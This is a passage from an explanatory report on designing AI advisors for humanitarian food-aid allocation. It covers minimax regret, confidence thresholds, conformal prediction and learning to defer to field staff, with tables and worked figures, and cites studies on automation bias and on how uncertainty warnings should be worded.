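The calculation assumes that the last ration delivered to a district does as much good as the first. Splitting the convoy looks even better if the first rations go to the hungriest families, but worse if a second route needs its own trucks and escort. In this example, an even split stops reducing the largest regret once the second route uses up 4,000 of the 20,000 rations. Some aid can't be split at all, and *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment can also rule out treating similar people differently.

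A planner who assigns probabilities to B's need has less reason to split. If 0.6 is the best guess for both districts, every allocation does the same good on average, and splitting reduces the worst regret without reducing that average. But if the road closed because of a siege, B's need is probably in the upper part of its range. If B's expected need is 0.7, sending everything to B does the most good on average, and an even split gives up 0.05, or 1,000 well-placed rations, to protect against a bad outcome.

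#### Objections to minimax regret

Planners like the rule because it needs no probabilities and its clear procedure helps them avoid suspicions of favouritism. They also like that its result isn't affected by disasters that would be equally bad whatever they chose. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes these attractions, but also several serious faults.

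Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the convoy can't be split, and the figures below show how many thousands of people in need it would feed.

| Destination | If the siege ends | If the siege continues |
|---|---|---|
| Market town | 12 | 12 |
| Hill district | 6 | 17 |
| Mining town beyond the hills | 3 | 20 |

With only the market town and the hill district on the list, their largest regrets are 5 and 6, so the convoy goes to the market town. Adding the mining town raises the market town's largest regret to 8, while the hill district's stays at 6 and the mining town's is 9. The convoy now goes to the hill district, although nothing has changed in either of the original places. An official who wanted food for the hill district could get it by adding the mining town to the list. The rule can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

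The result depends heavily on the most extreme scenarios. In the convoy case, only the 0.3 and the 0.9 affect it, and raising the 0.9 to 1.0 increases B's share from 50% to 57%. The hill district has the widest possible bounds, 0 and 1, which would give it 65% of the convoy if the other candidate were the riverside district, surveyed at 35%. Few planners would accept that split, and it could reward authorities who keep surveyors out.

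When the data come from a sample, the rule often has many solutions, according to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), so two advisors could both follow it and give different advice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out a version whose plans stay consistent as new data arrive, but its choices can still depend partly on rejected options.

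An advisor should use regret to explain a choice, not to make it automatically. A planner can use a statement such as "If we send everything to A, up to 6,000 rations could have done more good in B," provided the advisor also says where the bounds behind that figure came from.

### Setting a confidence threshold

An advisor may handle thousands of households or patients, too many to work through one at a time. Developers usually use selective prediction, in which the system abstains on every case where its confidence score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold normally reduces errors, but the system also answers fewer cases.

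Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, measured the trade-off between how many cases a model answers and how often it is right. The model assigned patients from 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. When it answered every case, it was right 35% of the time. When it answered only 23% of cases, it was right on 64% of them. When it answered only 8%, it was right on 86% of them, but somebody would still need to decide for the other 92% of patients.

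Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose the confidence threshold so that the error rate on answered cases stays below a target with high probability. Their method tries a threshold on a separate set of cases with known answers, counts the trained model's mistakes among those it answers, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If that rate is below the target, the method lowers the threshold so that the model answers more cases. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the model's top five guesses would include the right label in at least 98% of the cases it answered. The model still answered almost 60% of all cases.

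Guarantees of this kind need a lot of test cases. If a model answers *m* independent cases without a mistake, the highest error rate *b* that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves

(1 − *b*)<sup>*m*</sup> = 0.05

With 25 cases, about as many as the Nigerian states in the test of WFP-style models, *b* is 11%. Lowering *b* to 2% would take 149 cases without a mistake, and more if the developers also used those cases to choose the threshold.

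#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range with a guaranteed probability of containing the true figure. Suppose a model has estimated hunger in 99 districts where surveys later showed the true figure. To get 90% intervals, developers sort the 99 errors by size and take the 90th smallest. If that error is 8 percentage points, the interval for a new district is the model's estimate plus or minus 8 points. An estimate of 18% then has an interval of 10% to 26%. Because this interval includes the 20% threshold for a crisis grade, the advisor should flag the grade.

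The method works with any model, because a bad model simply gets wide intervals. But it requires the new district to be exchangeable with the 99, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. If it isn't exchangeable, the intervals can contain the true value much less often than the stated rate, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains.

The guarantee also holds only on average across districts. If four-fifths of districts are accessible, intervals that contain the true value in 95% of accessible districts and 70% of restricted ones have 90% coverage overall.

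#### Why the guarantees fail in unsurveyed places

Both methods assume that new cases resemble those used to set the threshold, which is unlikely for a district that fighting has cut off.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that conformal prediction's guarantee held on familiar images but failed on images from a different source. The guarantee also fails if the images look the same but a disease becomes more common. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new source restored it. That is encouraging for a hospital but of little help to an agency that can't survey the hill district even once.

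Statisticians can sometimes correct for the difference by giving more weight to the test cases that most resemble the new one. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out two requirements for this correction. First, some test cases must resemble the new one, so the correction can't work for a besieged district if no surveyed district was under siege. Second, places with the same recorded data must have the same pattern of outcomes. This requirement fails when data are missing not at random, as they probably are in a besieged district.

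#### Thin records and outdated records

Doku's main finding is that abstention works well when the problem is too little data and badly when the world has changed. One test used film ratings and measured confidence by the number of past ratings. For new users, error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as the system abstained on more cases, up to a quarter of them. When the system had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, error first fell from 1.027 to 1.021, then rose to 1.035. Some users had many old ratings, which counted as high confidence, but their tastes had since changed.

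Counting surveys would also mislead an advisor about a town with eight good surveys from before a siege, because the town would look like the best-documented place on the list. In the film test, training five models and abstaining where they disagreed worked better, cutting error from 1.024 to 1.001.

Film ratings are only indirect evidence about famine, and Doku assumes that change is unrelated to the amount of data, which is rarely true in a war. A count of recent surveys might therefore be a better guide to confidence than Doku's results suggest, and a count of all surveys could be a worse one.

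### Who loses when the advisor abstains

A threshold that lowers the average error can leave some groups worse off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five sets of photographs, X-rays and text. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, cutting the answer rate from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. The gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.

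This happens when a model relies on a shortcut that fails for one group. Many patients with fluid around the lung have a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then miss the fluid, with high confidence, in patients without a tube, who may be the ones nobody has treated yet. Raising the confidence threshold removes low-confidence answers but doesn't remove these errors.

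A food-crisis model could fail in the same way. If it learned from districts with working clinics that few admissions mean little malnutrition, it might give a district a low-risk rating with high confidence when admissions are low only because the one clinic there has closed. No confidence threshold would catch the error, so the advisor wouldn't abstain.

Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy: a training method that minimises error for the worst-served group instead of average error. Accuracy became more even across groups, and abstaining then helped all of them. But the method needs examples with known outcomes from each group, and agencies have few verified outcomes from besieged districts.

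#### Unequal answer rates

Later research has also looked at which groups receive no answer. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, set a single confidence threshold so that three image models would answer about 80% of cases. On bird photographs, the answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below the overall rate. A different confidence score cut the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second set of images, the same change raised error in the worst group by 5 to 7 points and barely narrowed the gap in one of the models. No score was best everywhere, so an agency would have to test the scores on its own cases.

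*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) says that small groups are particularly exposed because there are few examples to learn from. It proposes deciding such cases consistently with the larger group they belong to. That would be dangerous for a besieged district, which may be far worse off than its region. Abstention can also help fairness. The paper cites earlier work showing that a system forced to answer every case can't always meet certain fairness standards.

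Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compared withholding uncertain predictions with showing them alongside a warning, using lending and reoffending as examples. They conclude that a warning is easier to defend under UK law, because people in under-represented groups still get the benefit of the prediction. They leave open whether warnings lead to better decisions.

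An agency should at least record the advisor's answer rate and error rate separately for surveyed and unsurveyed districts, and for displaced and settled households. If the advisor answers 90% of cases in one group and 50% in the other, 10% of the first group's cases and 50% of the second's are decided by default.

### A decision table

Whether the advisor should recommend, flag or withhold also depends on whether the agency can correct a mistake in time. If a truck goes to the wrong district this week, the agency can send it to the right one next week, but it can't correct a mistake with the last convoy before the rains close the road, or reverse the closure of a feeding centre in time.

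| What the advisor knows | The agency can correct a mistake soon | The agency can't correct a mistake in time |
|---|---|---|
| One choice is best across the whole plausible range | Recommend | Recommend, once a second person has checked the inputs |
| The best choice depends on where the truth lies, and waiting would do serious harm | Flag: send aid now and check at the same time | Flag: choose the cheaper mistake, or split the aid if both places can use part of it |
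| Checking first is best, and somebody will do it in time | Abstain, with last month's aid as the default until then | Abstain, and hold the stock until the result arrives |
| Nobody has tested the model anywhere comparable | Flag: send a small first delivery with people who can report back | Defer to somebody who has seen the district |
| Missing data are the only reason to cut aid | Flag: continue last month's aid and ask for a check | Defer, and keep aid running until that person decides |

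## When to hand the decision to field staff

An AI advisor should hand a case to field staff when a particular person is likely to judge it better, or when the choice depends on value judgments the model shouldn't make or authority it doesn't have. It should state which reason applies, because the reason determines whom to ask and what to ask them.

In the hill district, field staff have better information than the AI advisor. Local partners were there last week, and the field coordinator in the market town can ask them whether families have started eating their seed grain, which no database records.

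Choosing who gets the last of the feeding centre's twelve beds can be a question of values. Suppose child A has a 50% chance of surviving without the bed and 60% with it, while child B has a 75% chance without it and 95% with it. Child A is in more danger, but child B would gain twice as much from the bed. Even if these figures are exact, they don't determine who should get it. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes the same conflict in public services, where policy often requires staff to put the most vulnerable first but managers judge them by results, which favours the people who would benefit most.

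A nurse shouldn't have to settle that question at the bedside every night. The clinic's medical lead or the health ministry can settle it once, in writing, and the advisor can then apply the rule. So when the advisor defers because it lacks the authority to decide, it should often go to a senior manager, a ministry or a community committee instead of field staff.

Sometimes the field staff have no current information either. If the partners had last reached the hill district in spring, the coordinator would have the same old survey as the advisor and would also be guessing. The advisor should then suggest asking other witnesses, such as traders, drivers or people who have just left the district on foot. If nobody can reach any in time, it should compare the harm from each possible mistake across the whole plausible range of need, recommend the option that risks less harm, and flag the uncertainty.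 Someone with authority still has to approve the recommendation, but the advisor shouldn't treat that approval as new evidence about hunger.

### How a model learns when to defer

In selective prediction, whether a model answers depends only on its own confidence. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which also takes account of how well the person decides. The paper gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should answer those cases itself rather than defer, despite its uncertainty.

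The same thing can happen with districts. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| Type of district | Model is right | Staff are right | Defer if the model is under 80% sure | Defer if staff do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, recently surveyed | 90% | 80% | Model | Model |
| Many displaced people staying with relatives | 85% | 95% | Model | Staff |
| Remote herding, rarely visited | 65% | 55% | Staff | Model |

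If the three types are equally common, the confidence rule gets 77% of cases right, which is worse than using the model for everything (80%). Comparing the model with the staff raises the figure to 83%. The herding districts still need a flag, because the adviser is right only 65% of the time there.

To learn such a rule, developers train the model on a loss that covers the model and the person together:

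joint loss = average of [(1 − *d*) × loss from the model's answer + *d* × (loss from the person's answer + cost of asking)]

Here *d* is 1 if the model defers a case and 0 if it answers. Madras and colleagues proved that if the person's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer is equivalent to ordinary training with a fixed penalty for abstaining. The two methods differ only because people are better at some cases than others.

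A yes-or-no choice like *d* is hard to train directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved this by treating "defer" as one more label, next to "crisis" and "no crisis". For each past case, training raises the score of the correct label. If the person got that case right, it also raises the score of "defer".

Suppose that in a certain kind of district there is a 70% chance of crisis, and staff judge 80% of such districts correctly. With enough data, the scores settle at

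- crisis: 0.7 / 1.8 = 39%
- no crisis: 0.3 / 1.8 = 17%
- defer: 0.8 / 1.8 = 44%

"Defer" has the highest score, so the model passes the case to the person. In general, it defers whenever the person's answer is more likely to be right than its own best answer.

That rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. Mozannar and Sontag's framework can also weight some mistakes more heavily than others, which matters in aid because missing a crisis is worse than sending needless aid. With the earlier weights of 10 for a missed crisis and 1 for needless aid, a model that is right 90% of the time, but whose mistakes are all missed crises, has an average weighted error of 1.0 per decision. A coordinator who is right 80% of the time, but whose mistakes are all needless deliveries, has an average of 0.2. The advisor should defer to the coordinator, even though she is wrong twice as often.

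#### Why the two parts should learn together

Mozannar and Sontag show that training a simple model first and deciding afterwards when it should defer can fail. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert judges the larger one perfectly. A model that can draw only one straight line between the labels fits neither group when it is trained on both. If the model and the deferral rule are trained together, the model leaves the larger group to the expert and fits the smaller one well.

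An aid model could face the same problem if high grain prices indicate hunger in farming districts but are a weak indicator of it in herding districts. If staff judge herding districts well, the model can specialise in farming districts and leave herding districts to them.

None of this works when the AI should defer because field staff have the authority to decide. The joint loss can't score a decision about who gets the last bed, because that decision has no correct answer, and a model that closely matched past decisions would still have no right to make the next one. Developers should make these deferrals fixed rules.

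### The records this needs, and what to do with few

Each training record needs to include the information available at the time, what staff decided, and what turned out to be true. Staff should record their judgement before they see the model's answer, because otherwise the records will show how they respond to the model rather than how well they judge without it.

Medical screening has such records in large numbers. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to rely on a diagnostic model or a clinician. The team used 12,169 cases, 243 of them cancers, to fit it for breast screening in the UK. A country that grades 60 districts three times a year produces 180 records a year. If a fifth of them are crises, collecting 243 crisis records would take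 almost seven years, and few would come from places that nobody can enter.

CoDoC's design suits an agency with few records better than full joint training does. It leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and learns only which range of the model's scores should go to a clinician. It also smooths the estimates so that a few odd cases can't create a narrow band of deferrals. An agency could use an even simpler method and compare staff with the model in three or four broad types of district, as in the table above.

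Another option is to pool records of many people's decisions, which Madras and colleagues note can work because people often make similar mistakes. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a system trained to infer a person's pattern of errors from a few past decisions, as few as 20 in one test. But the ten "experts" in the study were simulated. Each was always right about most types of image and picked a wrong label at random for the rest. A coordinator's mistakes are unlikely to be so regular.

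Agencies can also ask staff about fewer past cases. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025), a system that chose which expert to consult on each training case matched the accuracy of consulting all of them, with less than 40% of the queries. But it needed the true answer for every case, which agencies mostly lack. An agency with money for only one should probably find out what happened in past cases rather than ask staff about them.

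### Where staff time does the most good

Suppose the coordinator can visit either a village of 2,000 people or a district of 50,000 this week. The same penalties of 10 and 1 now apply per person. To keep the sums simple, assume that either everybody in a place is in crisis or nobody is, that a visit reveals which, and that the agency has enough food for both places.

| | Village | District |
|---|---|---|
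| People | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of crisis | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost per person of sending nothing | 5 | 1 |
| Expected cost per person of sending aid | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper choice without a visit | Send aid | Send aid |
| Gain from a visit | 1,000 | 45,000 |

Visiting the district is worth 45 times as much as visiting the village. The district has 25 times as many people, and a visit there also gains more per person because the district's probability is closer to the 1/11 cutoff. The gain per person is greatest at that cutoff, where sending aid and sending nothing have the same expected loss. A system that sorted cases by uncertainty would send the coordinator to the village instead, because the village's probability is 50%, the most uncertain value possible.

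The difference is starker if staff can be wrong. If visits give the right answer 90% of the time, the gain in the district falls to 35,500, and the gain in the village falls to zero. If the coordinator reported no crisis in the village, the chance of one would still be 10%, just above the 1/11 cutoff. The agency would therefore send food whatever she reported, and the visit would waste her week.

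Ranking visits by total gain puts small places last nearly every time. An agency that ranks this way should reserve some visits for small places and divide each visit's gain by the days the trip takes.

#### Queues

Each case sent to a busy coordinator delays others. If she settles one a day and five are waiting, a sixth will wait six days for a decision. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out when a language model should pass questions to experts who have a backlog. It should ask when the expected harm from its own mistake outweighs the effort of asking and the future delays from a longer queue combined. As the backlog grows, the model should therefore answer more of the borderline cases itself.

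Their experiments used mathematics and medical exam questions and assumed that experts are always right. As in aid work, the system finds out whether the model would have been right only when it defers a case. If a model looks reliable after a few lucky answers, the system may stop deferring similar cases and never discover the mistake. To reduce this risk, their method starts from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so it defers more until it has evidence. An agency should also have staff check a small random sample of the cases the advisor answered.

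#### Saving a visit for later

A trip this week may use up the fuel for a more important one next week. Pokharel and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which a caseworker can depart from the standard rule only a limited number of times. The best policy is to make an exception only if the gain now exceeds the value of saving it for later.

Suppose the coordinator has fuel for one trip, and each week's best candidate is equally likely to offer a gain of 10,000 or nothing. A trip in the final week is worth 5,000 on average, so with two weeks left she should travel only for a gain above 5,000. With three weeks left, the minimum rises to 7,500 because she has two more chances to find something better. If the gain is instead 100,000 one week in 20 and otherwise nothing, the average is still 5,000, but the minimum with three weeks left is 9,750. When a few cases matter far more than the rest,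 as in a famine, it is worth holding some capacity back.

Pokharel and colleagues also examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern of assignments most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, and moved people towards scarce housing when places became available. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing. But if aid offices behave the same way, a district whose case arrives on a Friday in the last month of a grant is less likely to get a careful review.

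Better information can sometimes make a visit unnecessary. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes systems trained to choose both who should decide and what extra information to get for that person. The same information can help one person much more than another. Clinic admission lists, for example, might change a nutritionist's judgement of the hill district but not a logistics officer's.

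### Whether people correct a machine's mistakes

An AI advisor that defers to field staff assumes that their judgement adds something. The most encouraging field evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the screeners saw with the scores they should have seen, across 11,802 reports.

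Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. These seem to have been good decisions, because after the investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others.

Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Reports scored as riskiest carried a label that required a supervisor to approve any decision not to investigate. Screeners noticed some of the mistaken labels, but they still investigated 57% of the reports that had received one, compared with 66% of all labelled reports.

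De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that the screeners could still open the original records, where the faulty inputs were correct, and that they had learned the job before the tool arrived. An aid coordinator who sees only a ranking, and has never worked without one, may do worse. Many of the score errors were also small, and the study measured them against the score the tool should have produced rather than what later happened to the child.

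A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan is less encouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Physicians who received sound suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to look at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. Newer models have overtaken the one used, GPT-4o, but the researchers planted the errors, so the trial measured how physicians handle bad advice rather than how often AI gives it.

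These physicians could consult other sources too, so access to better information isn't enough. The screeners saw only a number, while the physicians read a plausible diagnosis. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have discouraged the screeners from checking the original records, but neither study tested this.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In another study it describes, some of the 62 judges outperformed the algorithm. It also reports that over half of the studies in an earlier review had a serious risk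 of bias. The judges' results suggest that an agency should measure how well particular people or teams decide, rather than assume that a human will catch mistakes.

#### When the person decides without the machine's advice

Clinicians assess the cases CoDoC defers to them as they normally would, without seeing an AI suggestion. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on UK breast screening, where two readers check each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than this process while finding as many cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

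Deferral helps only if the system can identify the cases a person will judge better. In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI products. With the other two, no rule for deferring based on the product's scores could have produced a significant improvement. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early disease. Deferral cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

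These tests used existing scans with confirmed diagnoses, and Google DeepMind (2023) itself described CoDoC's settings as hypothetical. They are good evidence that deferral can work where the correct answer is eventually known. A besieged district has no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis, so there is much less reason to trust a learned deferral rule there.

### Staff mistakes, pressure and danger

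Field staff have blind spots too. A coordinator may hear more from villages near the office, or from committees that speak her language. If staff underrate the needs of displaced families, giving staff more of those families' cases will leave more of the families without aid. Madras and colleagues recommend that a less biased model defer less often on groups the person judges unfairly.

A steady bias is easier to handle. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) shows that a consistently wrong expert can still be worth asking if the system learns to correct the answers. If a partner's estimates always turn out 10 points too high, the advisor can subtract 10. But the paper's method learns the true outcome after every decision. Without that feedback, an advisor could end up "correcting" the only accurate report it has.

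Staff may also know the right answer and be unable to give it. A coordinator who leaves a village off the list may have to keep living next to it. Disputes over lists led village officials in Indonesia to boycott a cash programme. In a war, an armed group may demand that food goes to its own supporters, and most of the aid workers killed or kidnapped are local staff. A message that names a staff member as the person who decided against a town could put that person in danger. The deferral research described here includes fees, time or delay as drawbacks of asking someone, but not danger to the person asked.

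The agency can lower the risk by asking local staff for facts and leaving the decision to a manager who lives elsewhere. "Are more than about a quarter of families beyond the road going without food?" is a safer question than "Should the hill district get the convoy?", and staff are better placed to answer it. The agency should keep staff names in a restricted record and use job titles in anything it circulates. Even a factual question can be dangerous to answer, so staff should be free to decline without giving a reason. The advisor should treat a refusal as a missing answer and never take it to mean that all is well.

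### Names, deadlines and silence

Every deferral should go to one named person, with a named backup. If a message goes to "the field team", each member can assume that somebody else will reply. Suppose each person answers 70% of messages in time. Adding a backup whose absences are unrelated to the first person's would reduce the share of cases with no timely answer from 30% to 9%. The backup helps much less if both people depend on the same phone mast, so the two should be in different towns.

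The deadline should be early enough for the answer to change what happens. If the trucks load on Wednesday afternoon, the coordinator might have until noon on Tuesday and the backup until noon on Wednesday. In a feeding centre the deadline may be ten minutes, so the person deciding has to be on duty. If nobody comes, the written protocol applies.

Someone with authority must also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. For the hill district, the default can't be to repeat last month's aid, because the district received nothing last month and would get nothing again. A complete deferral for the district might contain the following.

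| Item | Hill district |
|---|---|
| Reason | Partners visited last week, and the advisor has no data since spring |
| Question | Are more than about a quarter of families going without food? |
| Who answers | Field coordinator, by noon on Tuesday |
| Backup | Nutrition officer in the next town, by noon on Wednesday |
| Who decides | Head of the country office, before loading starts |
| If nobody answers | The partners take 2,000 rations on their next trip and report what they find |

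Silence needs different treatment when the advisor has deferred because it lacks the authority to decide. If the ministry doesn't say which child should have priority, the existing written rule stands, or the case goes to the next person with the authority to decide. A missed deadline doesn't give the advisor that authority. The advisor should record that nobody decided the case, so that managers can see how often the default is used in place of a decision.

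## Writing the warning so that staff can use it

A logistics officer may have two minutes to read the advisor's recommendation before booking trucks. If the advisor recommends the riverside district but the hill district might need the food more, the flag has to tell her what to do about that. This message doesn't:

> Send the convoy to the riverside district. Hill district: 19% of households badly short of food. Confidence: low. Data may be incomplete or out of date. Please interpret with caution.

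The officer can't tell that the 19% is eighteen months old, or whether "caution" means sending the hills more food or less. This version gives her something to act on:

> The convoy should go to the riverside district, where 35% of households were badly short of food last month, unless more than about a third of households in the hill district are badly short too, in which case it should go there instead. The model's estimate for the hill district is 28%, with a range of 11% to 45%. The true figure is probably higher, because fighting has closed the road and the model was trained on data from places that surveyors could reach. The last survey there is eighteen months old, and we have no market prices since March or clinic records since May. The field coordinator can ask the partners who visited last week whether the shortage is above a third, and should reply by noon on Tuesday. If nobody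 replies, the convoy goes to the riverside district and the partners take 2,000 rations to the hills on their next trip.

| Part of the flag | In this message | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and range | 28%, from 11% to 45% | The officer treats 19% as current |
| Missing or old inputs | Survey, prices, clinic records | Nobody knows which gap to fill |
| Likely direction of the error | Probably too low | The officer reads "uncertain" as "probably fine" |
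| What would change the advice | More than about a third of households | A new report arrives and nobody knows whether it matters |
| Who can find out, and by when | Field coordinator, noon on Tuesday | Everyone waits for someone else |
| Default | 2,000 rations on the partners' next trip | The hill district gets nothing again |

The one-third mark comes from the riverside district's 35% and assumes that the two districts have similar populations. If the hill district had twice as many people, a rate of 17.5% there would mean as many hungry people as in the riverside district.

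The advisor should say that a figure is probably too high or too low only when it has a reason to think so. If WFP stopped surveying an area because it seemed better off, "probably too low" could be wrong.

### How people read ambiguous figures in Darfur, Ethiopia and Yemen

*Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* (Colombo and Altare, 2025) describes three cases in which a few more words beside a figure might have prevented confusion.

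In 2004 a survey supported by the World Health Organization (WHO) put death rates in north and west Darfur above the emergency threshold, while a World Food Programme (WFP) survey put the rate for Darfur below it. The Washington Post called the figures "statistical anarchy". The WHO survey covered deaths among displaced people only, from June to August. The WFP survey also included residents, covered February to September, and averaged the results across the whole of Darfur. Colombo and Altare think the different populations and periods probably explain the disagreement, so both surveys could have been right. An advisor should therefore give the population and period next to every figure it compares.

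In 2023, clinics' reports from three regions of Ethiopia showed 66% of children fully vaccinated by their first birthday. The reports ran 6% to 16% above the clinics' own registers. People who knew the system offered two explanations. Some staff may have inflated the reports, which would make the 66% too high, while others put vaccinating children ahead of filling in records, which would make it too low. When an advisor knows of reasons a figure could be too high and reasons it could be too low, it should give both.

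In 2018 and 2019, aid organizations disputed whether the word "famine" fit Yemen. Save the Children said the country was close to the worst famine in a century, and Médecins Sans Frontières replied that no good data supported that claim. Colombo and Altare point out that people can starve in large numbers without a famine classification. In South Sudan, most of the excess deaths between 2014 and 2018 occurred in Phases 3 and 4. A flag about whether famine is "confirmed" may therefore distract a planner from the more useful question of where to send food next.

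These are short case descriptions in an opinion article, and they don't show that clearer wording would have changed what anyone did. Experiments can test that more directly, but nearly all of them use tasks very different from allocating aid.

### What a well-aimed warning can do

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested warnings with a puzzle. A person tells an AI model which piece to place but can't see the board, so they have to judge from the model's message whether it chose correctly. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. About 64% of the moves were wrong. Each person saw one version of the messages.

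| What people saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, plus a hedge on some of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same, plus a hedge wherever the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and the board itself | 30% | 65% |

The exact description contained no warning, but it cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points because people could compare it with what they had asked for. A survey's date and a list of missing inputs may help an aid planner in the same way.

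Adding a hedge cut acceptance by another 21 points, a difference that was barely statistically significant. But the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed those hedges, and no real advisor would. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all moves. Acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. An agency should therefore base flags on facts about the data, such as a survey's age or a closed clinic, and not only on the model's uncertainty.

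The ordinary wording of language models is a poor substitute for a flag. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedges were informative but not enough to rely on. When a question lacked needed context, only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, and both conditions are likely in a famine. Having ordinary software fill in the six parts of the flag from the data inventory is safer, with a language model, if the agency uses one, only turning them into sentences.

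### Numbers, words and too much detail

"Need may be higher" is true whether the real figure is 30% or 60%, but staff would redirect the convoy only at 60%. A range shows them whether need could be that high. The warning also has to explain the reason for the gap in words, because the officer wouldn't know from a percentage to call the coordinator.

Uncertainty scores alone don't reliably improve decisions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of reasoning, or for each word. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant difference. Scoring each word raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step reduced web searches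 from 34% of questions to 25%, perhaps because people treated the scores as a check. The scores came from the model and were often overconfident, so the study doesn't show that accurate scores would also fail. It suggests keeping the warning short and giving the reader a specific check to make.

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they find out quickly when the scores were wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence, and told them the answer after each of 50 trials. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. The researchers estimate that before any feedback, people took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. A planner may never find out what happened in the hill district, so she has little chance to learn the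 same correction.

Phrasing may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. But explaining uncertainty may not change how sure people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 both with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and with no explanation. An agency should therefore judge a flag by whether it leads to better decisions and useful phone calls, not by whether it makes staff feel less confident.

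### Telling staff that the advisor has no answer

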